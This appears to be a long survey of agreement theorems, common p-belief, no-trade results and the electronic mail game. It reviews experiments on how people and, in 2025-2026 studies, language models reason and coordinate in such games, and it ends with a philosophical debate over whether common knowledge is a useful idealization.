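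Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in a survey also called *Agreeing to Disagree*, describe two scientists who start out 75% sure of a proposition that is false. After separate experiments, their opinions are 86% and 71%. They then exchange opinions and settle on 78%, further from the truth than they began. Exchanging opinions can also reveal less than exchanging evidence. In an example from a review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever*, two people each roll a fair die in private. Both give a probability of 1/6 to having rolled the same number, and this is common knowledge, so stating it teaches them nothing. If they told each other what they rolled, they would know whether the numbers matched.

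Strict common knowledge isn't necessary for agreement either. In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) add slight uncertainty about delivery times to the exchange of opinions. The contents of the messages then never become common knowledge, as with the generals who had no shared clock, yet the two opinions still become equal. Gonczarowski and Moses therefore propose a more permissive definition of common knowledge, based on what Ann knows when she sends a message and what Bob knows when he receives it, rather than on what both know at a single moment. They prove an agreement theorem for this definition too.

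### Small doubts at every order

The result is much more robust if we weaken common knowledge to common p-belief. Monderer and Samet proved that if two people's opinions are common p-belief, those opinions differ by at most 2(1 − p). This limit is 20 percentage points when p is 0.9 and 2 points when p is 0.99. Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved the limit to 1 − p, which is 10 points and 1 point for the same values of p.

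Neeman's proof also relies on averages. With common 0.9-belief, Ann's opinion is constant over one set of cases and Bob's is constant over another, and the overlap makes up at least 90% of each set. If the venture is sound in a share s of the overlap, both opinions must lie between 0.9s and 0.9s + 0.1, so they can differ by at most 0.1.

No smaller limit is possible. Suppose there are eleven equally likely cases, and the venture is sound in all but the eleventh. Ann can't tell the first ten cases apart, and Bob can't tell the last ten apart. In any of the middle nine cases, Ann is then certain that the venture is sound, and Bob is 90% sure. Each also gives the middle nine cases together a probability of 0.9, so these opinions are common 0.9-belief.

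The same calculation shows that large disagreements are rarely mutual knowledge of a high order. Suppose two opinions differ by d, and consider the cases in which they are mutual knowledge of some order. For the next order, both people must know that the true case is one of these. The cases in which Ann knows this and the cases in which Bob knows it overlap in at most a fraction 1 − d of the larger group. Each further order therefore multiplies the probability by at most 1 − d. If the opinions are 10 points apart, the chance that they are mutual knowledge of order 100 is at most 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. In the example with the reports, the chance that Ann and Bob both read report 1 is only 1 in 81.

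Earlier approximate theorems assumed that the possible cases could be listed one by one, which excludes quantities that vary continuously. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, remove this restriction. They require an event that each person can recognise with an error of at most a fraction δ of its probability, and during which the opinions are as stated except for a fraction ε. The opinions then differ by at most

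$$\frac{2\delta+\varepsilon}{1+\delta},$$

provided that 3δ + 2ε is at most 1. With both errors at 1%, the limit is about 3 points. The theorem also applies when people know only a range for each other's opinions, in which case each range must contain a value within this distance of some value in the other. It is more general than Neeman's result but less precise, since converting common p-belief into these terms gives a limit of 3(1 − p) instead of 1 − p.

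### Betting on private information

Suppose Bob will pay Ann 1 if the venture is sound, and Ann will pay Bob 1 if it is a fraud. If Ann thinks the probability that it is sound is 3/4 and Bob thinks it is 1/4, each expects to gain 1/2. But if they share a prior, it can't be common knowledge that they both expect to gain. If it were, Ann and Bob would both gain on average over all the cases compatible with what is common knowledge, which is impossible because whatever one wins the other loses.

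In 1982, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended this reasoning to markets. As Bonanno and Nehring summarise the resulting no-trade theorem, traders start with an allocation of goods that no exchange could improve for everyone, and then receive private information. It can't then be common knowledge that they are all willing to make some further trade. The theorem doesn't apply if traders have other reasons to trade, such as buying insurance, because the initial allocation isn't efficient in that case.

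When Ann and Bob have both read report 1, it is mutual knowledge of order 3 that each expects to gain from the bet. But they won't bet if each can refuse and their rationality is common knowledge. Bob refuses after reading his report 3, because he knows he would lose. Given his refusal, when Ann has read her report 3, Bob can accept only in the 72 cases of fraud, so she refuses too. Given her refusal, when Bob has read his report 2, Ann can accept only if the venture is sound, so he refuses. Ann then refuses after reading her report 2, because Bob can accept only if the venture is a fraud. That leaves the four cases in which both read report 1. The venture is sound in three of them, so Bob refuses in these cases too.

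This induction is much like the one in the electronic mail game, but here nobody bets, just as under common knowledge. Opinions can therefore change abruptly when almost common knowledge becomes common knowledge, even though trade does not.

Doubts about rationality can make some betting rational again. If Ann foolishly accepted more than a quarter of the time after her report 2, Bob would gain by accepting after his report 1, and Ann could then sensibly accept after her report 1. But rational traders can gain only what foolish ones lose. If people accept foolishly in at most 1% of cases and can lose at most 1, the rational traders' combined gain is at most 0.01 on average.

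### A weaker condition for trade

Morris found that ruling out large gains from trade requires a weaker condition than coordination does. A fact is weak common p-belief if it is common p-belief given people's actual information, or would be if they ignored some of it. Suppose an asset is worth between 0 and 1, and it is weak common p-belief that Ann values it at q₁ or more and Bob at q₂ or less. Morris proved that q₁ − q₂ is then at most 2(1 − p). If p is 0.99 and the asset is worth up to $100, their valuations can be at most $2 apart, so a modest transaction cost would prevent the trade.

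An event can be weak common p-belief for a much higher p than the highest at which it is common p-belief. In the earlier example where better information left both players worse off, the venture's soundness was never common 1/2-belief. But it was weak common 0.9-belief, because both players would have been 90% sure of it if they had ignored the accounts and the messages.

Ann can't ignore a missing confirmation when she chooses between A and B. Trade and agreement, however, depend on averages over everything she might have learned, and extra information doesn't change those averages. Any event with a probability of at least p is therefore weak common p-belief. People who are too far from common knowledge to coordinate may still be close enough that they can't both expect large gains from a bet.

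Morris also proves a partial converse. If an event has finitely many cases, defined by what each person knows, and is nowhere weak common p-belief, then there is some quantity about which the two people disagree by at least (1 − p)/2 throughout the event. For p = 0.9, that is 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Weak common p-belief is therefore the right condition for both agreement and trade, apart from the exact numbers.

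### Are shared priors reasonable?

People often disagree openly, and many bet on their disagreements. Doubts about what others know are unlikely to explain much of this. Two colleagues who state their opinions face to face and trust each other's honesty should come close to common knowledge of them, and even common 0.9-belief allows a gap of only 10 percentage points between their probabilities. If they remain 30 points apart, it is more likely that they started with different priors or that at least one of them processes information incorrectly.

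The economist John Harsanyi defended shared priors by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann acknowledged that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. He thought the evidence was inconclusive because each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in judging probabilities. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz noted in 2006 that economists usually justify shared priors by appealing to learning. That justification is more convincing for events that recur often than for a new kind of venture.

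The theorem still holds when people make some kinds of errors in processing information. Geanakoplos (1989) studied which errors people can make and still be unable to agree to disagree, and found that stricter conditions are needed to stop them from speculating. In *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection*, Lederman gives a counterexample to the agreement result and proposes a different condition to repair it.

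If priors differ, common knowledge no longer brings opinions together. By the same averaging argument, each person's opinion equals the probability that their own prior assigns, given what is common knowledge. Even a tiny difference in priors can then lead to opposite opinions. Suppose Ann and Bob agree about everything except a rare alarm, to which both give a probability of one in a million. Ann believes the alarm would go off only if the venture were sound, and Bob believes it would go off only if the venture were a fraud. Their priors never differ by more than one in a million about any event. But if they hear the alarm together, it becomes common knowledge that Ann is certain the venture is sound and Bob is certain it is a fraud, and they will gladly bet against each other. Bach and Cabessa report a general result by Bach and Andrés Perea that people with arbitrarily close priors can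 have common knowledge of completely opposed opinions.

This can't happen if the priors are close in proportion. Suppose Bob's prior probability for every case is within a factor of 1.1 of Ann's. If their opinions are common knowledge and hers is 50%, his must be between 45% and 55%, no matter how rare the event they have both observed.

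## How people and language models play these games

In Rubinstein's theory, what players can do changes abruptly when a million automatic confirmations are replaced by common knowledge. Experiments with people have mostly found no such abrupt change. People often risk choosing B after a few messages, and slight noise in their private information changes their behaviour only a little. With practice, though, they sometimes move towards the theory's predictions.

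### People in the mail game

In his 2003 book on behavioural game theory, Colin Camerer discusses an experiment with a variant of the mail game. As Strzalecki summarises it, people at first coordinated after a certain number of messages, but as they kept playing, they needed more messages, until they could not coordinate at all.

They therefore reached the outcome of Rubinstein's induction, though they could have done so without working through it. Suppose that in the joint venture, with a 1/10 chance of losing each message, both players choose B once they have sent two messages. When Ann has sent exactly two, she then loses 11/19 on average, as in the original induction. If she notices, she starts to wait for a third message. Choosing B then becomes a losing choice for Bob when he has sent exactly two, so he learns to wait as well, and the number of messages they require keeps rising. Each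 player only has to notice which choices lose money, without considering what the other is thinking.

These lessons become rarer as the players require more messages. Ann has sent exactly two messages in 15% of sound ventures when both players require two, but exactly ten in fewer than 3% when both require ten. Learning of this kind should therefore slow down, and the amount of coordination seen in an experiment may depend on how long it lasts. Strzalecki suggests that models of limited reasoning may describe how people first play such games, while standard equilibrium theory may matter more when they interact often.

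Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012), in *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission*, ran several versions of the game in the laboratory to test whether people behave as Binmore and Samuelson predict when they can choose whether to send a message, or when messages are costly. The results generally did not support those predictions.

### Public and private signals

The investment game allows a more direct test of the jump from public information, where many cutoffs are possible in equilibrium, to small private errors, where only one is. Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels (2004) compared the two cases in groups of fifteen. Each person chose between a fixed payment and a risky action that paid Y if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. Y ranged from 10 to 90. In some sessions everyone saw Y, while in others each person saw only a private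 signal of Y that could be wrong by up to 10.

The difference in behaviour was small. Under both conditions people tended to take the risk when Y, or their signal of it, was above some cutoff. This cutoff was closer to the prediction of global-game theory when signals were private. Public information moved it towards the equilibrium that is best for everyone, so people took the risk somewhat more readily. Changes in the payoffs also moved the cutoffs in the direction the theory predicts. But the groups with public information were about as predictable as the others, even though their game has many more equilibria in theory.

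The theory therefore predicted the direction of the effect correctly but was wrong about its abruptness. Terri Kneeland's re-analysis (2016) suggests that limited depth of reasoning explains this, and the two-player investment game shows how it can. Suppose level-0 players invest with probability 0.7 whatever they see. A level-1 player then invests if θ seems to be above 0.3. If θ is public, players at every higher level do the same. If signals are private, with σ = 0.1, players at each higher level have to allow for the chance that the other player's signal fell below the previous level's cutoff.

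| Player | Cutoff when θ is public | Cutoff with private signals |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Level 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Level 3 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Level 4 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Ideal player | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.50 |

Players who carry out two or three steps invest a little more readily when θ is public, and their cutoffs with private signals are closer to the theory's 0.5. This is the pattern that Heinemann and colleagues found. The gap also disappears as the errors shrink. With σ = 0.01, a level-2 player's cutoff is 0.307, almost the same as with public information. So for players of any fixed depth, there is no discontinuity at the limit. (The example depends on the assumption about level 0. If level-0 players toss a coin, every cutoff is 0.5 under both conditions.)

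Antonio Cabrales, Rosemarie Nagel and Roc Armenter (2007) found that people can learn through experience to play as the theory predicts. In their main game, players with noisy signals converged on the risk-dominant outcome after enough rounds. However, players who knew the payoffs exactly behaved in much the same way, so the noise was probably not the main reason. In a second game, where the researchers expected learning to lead to a different outcome, some sessions had not reached equilibrium after 50 rounds.

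These results count against the idea that tiny doubts about payoffs drive behaviour, but they support the global-game prediction itself. An economist who uses the theory to forecast how higher costs affect a currency attack may get the direction right even if the traders never carry out the elimination.

### Messengers and loudspeakers

Kyle Thomas and three colleagues (2014) varied what people knew about each other's knowledge. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit, or try to work with a partner for a larger profit that they would get only if the partner did the same. Some learned of the opportunity privately. Others heard about it from a messenger who also told them something about what their partner knew, so they had shared knowledge. In a third case, a loudspeaker announced it to everybody. More people tried to work together after the loudspeaker announcement than with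 either private or shared knowledge.

Thomas and colleagues conclude that the mind treats common knowledge as a category of its own. This would explain how people can see a public announcement as very different from a series of private messages without thinking through infinitely many levels of knowledge. Their finding also looks more like a jump than any result from the experiments with noisy signals.

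But the messengers gave people only a few levels of knowledge rather than a very large number, so the experiment doesn't test the jump Rubinstein predicts. Lederman also counts it among the experiments in which many people take the risk on a finite number of messages, which players who followed the mail game's induction would never do. A loudspeaker changes the strength of people's beliefs as well as the number of levels, since everyone can be nearly certain that everyone else heard it, so common p-belief could account for the result without any special category.

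### Guessing what others will guess

The usual test of how deeply people reason is a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players guess at random, they average 50, so level-1 players guess 33, level-2 players 22 and level-3 players 15. Repeatedly eliminating dominated guesses leaves only 0.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that people's first guesses average about 37. The most common guesses match one or two steps of reasoning, though game theorists guess lower. In Nagel's 1995 experiments, guesses fell as groups repeated the game.

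We can learn little about how a player would behave in the mail game from seeing her guess 0, as an ideal player would, because the guessing game has no discontinuity. Guesses fall towards 0 as players reason more deeply. If we treat each player as trying to match two-thirds of the average she expects, beliefs beyond the tenth order can change her guess by less than 2.

The game is more informative about what players believe about each other. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) gave it to 28 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 50 times for each of three kinds of opponent, which the prompt described as humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you". Twenty-one of the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, guessed differently depending on the opponent, with a median guess of 20 against humans and 0 against either kind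 of AI. The other seven, mostly older or smaller, either made no clear distinction between opponents or made an odd one. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50 against everyone.

Kim takes the difference as a sign of self-awareness. A simpler reading is that the models had learned that people reason for a step or two and assumed that AIs reason without limit. Their guess against people was quite good, since the target is about 25 if people average 37. Their guess against the AIs of the time was worse. If the 28 models had played one another, each making its typical guess, the target would have been around 5 or 6, and 0 would not have won. The models overestimated one another's rationality, or at least how alike they were. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so these numbers are out of date, but any model that expects every AI to be an ideal player could make the same mistake.

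People may make a similar assumption about language models. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that people chose lower numbers in a guessing game against language models than against other people.

### Ten steps of reasoning

The guessing game is a poor test of a model's depth of reasoning because its solution appears in many textbooks. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* cites two other studies from 2026 that illustrate the problem. In one, models kept choosing the textbook action after the researchers changed the payoffs to make it wrong. In the other, models did much worse on games with randomly generated payoffs than on familiar games.

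The paper's own games are less familiar. In one, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player also gets a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the other, or 8 for asking for 1 less. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10, so a player's choice indicates their depth of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B played this game and three others. In some cases the prompt described the opponent's depth, and in others the models had to infer it from 30 of the opponent's past choices. The table shows how often they chose exactly the right action when those past choices were fairly consistent.

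| Game | Depth described | Depth inferred from play |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a sum by simultaneous demands | 49–88% | 1–3% |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game when the prompt described the depth, but it was within one step of the right answer at least 91% of the time. It made each step correctly but tended to stop one step early. Most of the other three models' errors also came from taking the wrong number of steps. People rarely get beyond about four steps in comparable experiments, so these models can reason much more deeply than people when the prompt describes the depth.

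Working out the opponent's depth of reasoning was harder. In two of the games the models almost always failed to do this, though they did better when they mentioned in their written reasoning what the opponent expected of them. This skill may matter more for coordination than the ability to reason through many steps. In the mail game, ten steps are enough to rule out B after five messages, but whether a player should follow the induction depends on whether the other player will.

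### Coordinating without messages

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues tested thirteen models in games played once, without messages. They told each model that the other player was the same model. They scored each result from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium (one in which both players follow the same strategy). Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. The other eleven were small open-weight models, and their results varied widely.

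A model can score high without doing better than equilibrium theory allows. The A/B game is a version of the stag hunt, one of the seven kinds of game, and both players choosing B is an equilibrium that would score 1. A high score there shows that the models avoided the risk-dominant but worse equilibrium, at least when they knew the payoffs exactly. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, GPT-5.6 Luna departed from the usual idea of a rational player by scoring around one half, perhaps because it expected a copy of itself to choose as it did.

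Several of the small models scored below −0.5 in games that reward players for choosing different actions, because two copies of the same model tended to choose the same one. Most small models also did badly in teams of two or three, especially with three actions to choose from. The researchers did not test the two stronger models in teams, because of the cost.

Similar players can also coordinate through what Schelling called focal points, options that stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which about 50 people at each place tried to pick the same answer from a list. The main comparison used seven open models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-oss. When simply asked to pick an answer,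 the models agreed with each other more often than people did. When asked to coordinate, they remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, some of which depended on shared culture. When prompted to give the most culturally relevant answer, the models matched or exceeded the human level.

More reasoning did not help. The larger GPT-oss model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the options. If nothing in the problem singles out an answer, more reasoning may only produce a better justification for an arbitrary choice.

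Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, find the same weakness in a game where it lowers the players' payoffs. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. They share all payoffs, gaining 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off for free, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal himself. Either player can also give up for a small payoff. If Bob is going to guess, using the light is better than removing the wall only if Alice is more than 75% sure that he will read it as she intends. They have not agreed on a code, so "on" could as easily mean "dog" as "cat", and she should remove the wall for a certain payoff of 5.

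Most of the leading models tested did not do this reliably. In one game Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that any code would be arbitrary but then decided that "on" naturally meant "cat", while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that it meant "dog". Grok 4.1 Fast turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not tell which one it was. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall, although they are weaker at mathematics and programming.

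GPT-5.2 did worse when it knew that its partner was a copy, even though both copies should find the same code natural. It removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from 75%, and turned the light on for both animals. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions was more dependable than extra reasoning. It led the models to choose the safe option consistently, though in another game it also stopped them from forming a useful convention.

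In the light game, these models took a risk that required 75% confidence when they had reason to be only about 50% confident. This mistake is roughly the opposite of staying out of a sound venture after many messages.

### When messages are unreliable

Two studies from 2026 come closer to the generals' problem because players exchange messages that may be misleading. In both, the same players meet for several rounds, so neither is a pure test of a single choice.

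In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of identical models play a stag hunt, in which hunting a stag succeeds only if enough players join. The seven models tested included GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2.5. In the main version, at least three of five players had to hunt the stag. Players reported in turn, and each saw the earlier reports. For some players, a program secretly reversed both the report and the action that counted.

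| Players whose choices the program reversed | Success by the models' own choices | Success after the reversals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the sudden drop in the last column comes from the program's reversals. If all five models choose the stag and the program reverses four of those choices, only one hunter is left. The models' own choices changed much less. They did respond to the reports, and a model was about 50 percentage points more likely to hunt the stag if every player before it had reported doing so than if none had.

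This gradual decline is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem. The payoff was 4 for a successful stag hunt, 0 for a failed one and 2 for the safe choice. If a player thinks each of the other four is equally likely to hunt or play safe, the chance that at least two of them will hunt is 69%, so hunting is the better choice. Such doubt leads players to choose A in the mail game, but it favours cooperation in the stag hunt that Liu and colleagues used.

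El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, used a more demanding stag hunt with four players. Hunting gave each player 10 if all four hunted and 0 otherwise, while the safe choice gave 3, so hunting was the better choice only for a player more than 30% sure that the other three would hunt. An earlier study had found that language models never all cooperated in this game without messages, but did so 96.7% of the time when each could first broadcast a single word. El Mir and colleagues limited who could see whose word, and told the models about the limits in one set of games but not in another. The main group of models was Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, all now old.

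| Who sees whose message | All four hunt, models told | All four hunt, models not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees every message | 70% | 100% |
| Each player sees two neighbours' messages | 5% | 100% |
| One player sees every message, the others see only hers | 0% | 80% |

The models with limited information cooperated almost perfectly when their prompts didn't mention the limits. El Mir and colleagues conclude that reasoning about what others might not have seen reduced cooperation, rather than the missing messages. But part of the difference must have another cause, because the rates in the first row differ by 30 points even though everyone could see every message in both sets of games. The prompts that didn't mention the limits also left out the number of players, which may have made the game look simpler.

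The theory does not require this collapse. The payoffs never changed and every model knew them, so all four hunting was an equilibrium regardless of what they could see. The models were more cautious than ideal players need to be. When the researchers planted a player who always promised to hunt and never did, the other players' rate of hunting fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second. But Qwen and Llama were not cautious enough, and often kept trying to cooperate when success was impossible.

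### The experiment nobody seems to have run

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested language models on the electronic mail game, or on an investment game that compares noisy private signals with public ones. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) covers a subject close to that of the investment game. It simulates a bank run with language models as depositors, and notes that predictions from global games are only as credible as their assumptions about who receives which signals. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a proposal to test whether groups of models can reach "approximate common knowledge" by talking. The test would check whether the models' first- and second-order beliefs agree, whether the models acknowledge each other's beliefs, and whether those beliefs stay stable. It could not distinguish common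 knowledge from mutual knowledge of a fairly low order, which is the difference that matters in the mail game.

Researchers could easily test this directly by having one group of models play with endless confirmations and another with confirmations that stop after two messages, keeping everything else the same. Ideal players can choose B only in the second case. The researchers would need to change the story and the payoffs, because a model that chose A after ten messages might only be repeating the answer from Rubinstein's paper. They would also need a version in which B is the right answer, to identify models that choose A just because it is safer.

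Existing results suggest two opposite guesses about what such a test would find. The first is that two models could reject a sound venture that two ordinary people would join after a couple of messages. Rubinstein's induction requires players to reason through many steps and to expect each other to do the same. Recent models can carry out many steps of reasoning, and the stronger models of 2025 assumed that other AIs would reason all the way to the textbook answer.

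Models that coordinate well without messages seem to do so mainly because they are similar and tend to favor the same options. Extra reasoning has not reliably improved or worsened their coordination. In the A/B game with known payoffs, two copies of a strong current model would probably both choose B, and this habit might well carry over to the mail game.

The second guess seems more likely for models that are given the game in an unfamiliar form and have no practice at it, but El Mir and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this. The models they tested became cautious as soon as they were told in the prompt that others might not have seen every message, and any explanation of the mail game's rules has to include the same information.

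## What ideal-agent models can tell social scientists

Experiments have found few of the abrupt changes in behaviour that theorists predict from common knowledge. Economists, linguists and philosophers still explain much everyday coordination by assuming that people have common knowledge. If nobody does, it is unclear what we can learn about real people from these explanations.

### Does anyone have common knowledge?

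A familiar objection is that common knowledge has infinitely many levels and human minds are finite. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argued that two people would have to make an infinite series of checks to establish it. Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, replies that a finite mind can grasp an infinite notion through a recursive definition. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of a natural number. Similarly, a fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it and knows that it is common knowledge, which does not require infinitely many checks. Knowing infinitely many things is also ordinary. In an example from Lederman's *Uncommon Knowledge* (2017), anyone who knows that there are no unicorns knows that there is not exactly one, that there are not exactly two, and so on. Lederman sets aside the worry about finite minds and raises a different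 one.

Two ideal reasoners, Roman and Columba, are on a game show. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with a boat chosen at random. If the new mast is taller and both players press a button, each wins $1,000. A player who presses alone, or presses when the new mast is not taller, pays $100. The new mast is 300 cm tall, and the players can see both the boat and each other's faces.

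The players lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, even though this seems as public as any fact could be. People misjudge heights slightly, and the hosts have publicly explained by how much. Lederman supposes that people are 80% accurate at telling which of two masts is taller when the heights differ by 3%. So if the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, he can't rule out that it looks 291 cm tall to Columba. If it did, she couldn't rule out that it looked 282 cm tall to him, and so on. After 37 steps the height is down to 97 cm. The players therefore lack mutual knowledge of order 38 that the mast is taller than 100 cm, which common knowledge would require. The argument works even if each player is sure how the mast looks to himself or herself, as long as each is slightly unsure how it looks to the other.

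Lederman extends the argument to facts that don't involve measurement. Small changes in shape and colour lead step by step from a sailboat to a piece of canvas on a pole, or from Roman to a rock. Rocks know nothing, so at some order the players no longer have mutual knowledge that Roman knows anything, and at the next order they have no mutual knowledge at all. These arguments assume that the players have common knowledge of how perception varies. Lederman accepts that people rarely have public information of this kind, so he claims only to have undermined the main reason for thinking that people have common knowledge, namely that nothing in principle stops them from reaching ever higher orders, and not to have proved that nobody ever has it.

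Immerman replied in 2021 that people sometimes know that something could not look a certain way to someone else. This is plausible for large differences, since Roman surely knows that the mast doesn't look 97 cm tall to Columba. But Lederman's argument moves in steps of 3%, so Immerman has to reject one of these small steps. Sbardolini objects that the reply doesn't help with another sceptical argument, based on Aumann's agreement theorem. Suppose two ideal reasoners with the same prior disagree about something, and their disagreement is public. The theorem implies that their disagreement can't be common knowledge, so not everything public is common knowledge. One can avoid this argument too, for instance by giving the two reasoners different priors. Sbardolini grants that each sceptical argument can be answered separately, but wants one reply that answers them all.

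A simpler argument that nobody ever has common knowledge doesn't involve perception. If a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is. So if Ann thinks there is any chance that Bob missed an announcement, its contents are not common knowledge between them, and nobody is ever completely certain of such things. This argument assumes that knowledge requires certainty, which is not how we normally use the word. Someone can know where her car is parked even though there is a tiny chance that a thief has taken it. But in most game-theoretic models, a person who knows a fact has ruled out every world in which it is false. The argument therefore applies to common knowledge as the theorems define it, but not to common p-belief with p below 1.

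Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, propose to explain what makes a fact public using Lewis's original account, which is based on reasons to believe rather than knowledge. Roman has good reason to believe that the mast is 300 cm tall, although he can't rule out 291 cm. He also has reason to believe that if it were 291 cm tall, Columba would have reason to believe it was between 282 and 300 cm. But he has no reason to believe that it is 291 cm tall, so he has no reason to continue the argument to lower heights. He and Columba can therefore have reason to believe, at every order, that the mast is taller than 100 cm, even though they don't have mutual knowledge of it at every order. This account explains well why the fact seems public, but it is less useful for working out whether to press the button, because that requires a probability rather than a reason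 to believe.

### When the missing orders matter

In Lederman's game, the lack of common knowledge doesn't prevent the players from winning. A player should press if their chance of winning is above 1/11 (about 9%). There is an equilibrium in which each player presses whenever the mast looks taller than some height close to 100 cm, so with a 300 cm mast both press and win. The steps in the argument establish only possibilities, and a remote possibility that the mast looks short to Columba has almost no effect on what Roman should do.

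The result is different if the penalty is $2,000, because a player must then be at least two-thirds sure of winning before she presses. Suppose the hosts choose evenly from a very wide range of heights, and the players' rationality is common knowledge. A player who sees a mast of about 100 cm doesn't press. A player who sees a slightly taller one thinks the other is almost as likely to see a shorter mast as a taller one. She is not two-thirds sure that he will press, so she doesn't press either. With Lederman's figure for the errors, each round of elimination raises the boundary by about 1.5%, so after a little over 70 rounds the players don't press even for a mast of 300 cm, three times as tall as the toy's.

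If the hosts have only three boats, with masts of 50, 150 and 300 cm, the problem disappears. A player who sees a mast of about 300 cm is practically certain which boat it is and that the other player can tell too. It is then common p-belief, with p close to 1, that the mast is taller than 100 cm, so both can press even with the larger penalty. Most public facts in daily life are like this. Few things are halfway between a street carnival and an ordinary street, so two friends watching a carnival can be confident of each other's beliefs even if Lederman is right that they lack common knowledge.

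Lederman's own explanation of coordination relies on experience. Roman only needs to know that Columba will press, and he can know this much as people know how to work a stove they have never used. When everyone can see that some joint action would be best for all, people usually do their part. This explanation seems right for passing someone on the pavement or handing over a bowl of soup. It is less helpful for a currency crisis, where the traders may never have been in a similar situation. Lederman acknowledges that working out which similarities people rely on is a difficult empirical problem.

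### A frictionless plane or boiling water?

The philosopher Dan Greco argued in 2014 that if the sceptical arguments are sound, we must give up the explanations in linguistics and economics that appeal to common knowledge. He thinks this would be too great a loss, so he rejects the arguments. Lederman thinks we would lose little. In his view, experiments, if anything, count against models with common knowledge, and such models are popular largely because they led to some elegant theorems.

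Someone who accepts the sceptical arguments could still keep the models if common knowledge is a harmless simplification. Timothy Williamson compared common knowledge to a frictionless plane. Lederman takes a similar view of common knowledge of rationality. Thomason also argues that common knowledge is no worse than other idealizations that logicians and economists find useful.

Ignoring friction often works well. Suppose a block starts sliding along a level surface at 2 metres per second. After one metre its speed is 1.95 metres per second if the coefficient of friction is 0.01, and 1.995 if it is 0.001. With no friction its speed would still be 2. The frictionless calculation is easier, and its result is nearly right when there is little friction. Philosophers of science call this kind of simplification a Galilean idealization.

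Sbardolini argues that common knowledge is not one:

1. If common knowledge were a Galilean idealization, the behaviour of people with mutual knowledge of order n would approach the behaviour of people with common knowledge as n increased.
2. In the electronic mail game it does not. The players choose A at every finite order, but can choose B with common knowledge.
3. So common knowledge is not a Galilean idealization, and ideally rational people who have it are not just simpler versions of us.

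Sbardolini agrees with the sceptics that ordinary people lack common knowledge, but holds that ideally rational people can have it. The sceptical arguments do not apply to ideally rational people, because they never disagree and always know how things look to one another. They differ from us in kind, and we can't predict our own behaviour from theirs.

On this view, boiling water is a better comparison than the frictionless plane. Physicists often model boiling by assuming that the water has infinitely many molecules. The water's properties then jump at the boiling point, whereas with finitely many molecules the equations give a steep but smooth change. The assumption is false, but it lets physicists ignore the number of molecules, which is irrelevant to why water boils. Sbardolini suggests that assuming common knowledge similarly lets theorists ignore how many orders of knowledge people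 have, and that coordination is in this sense an emergent phenomenon.

Philosophers of physics disagree about how to interpret such limits. Robert Batterman considers the infinite system essential to explaining the jump. Craig Callender and Jeremy Butterfield think a very steep curve for a finite system can also explain the jump, so nothing has to emerge at infinity. Greco similarly asked in a 2023 book whether models with common knowledge describe groups of people better than finite models that imitate it. Sbardolini leaves this open because the evidence is mixed.

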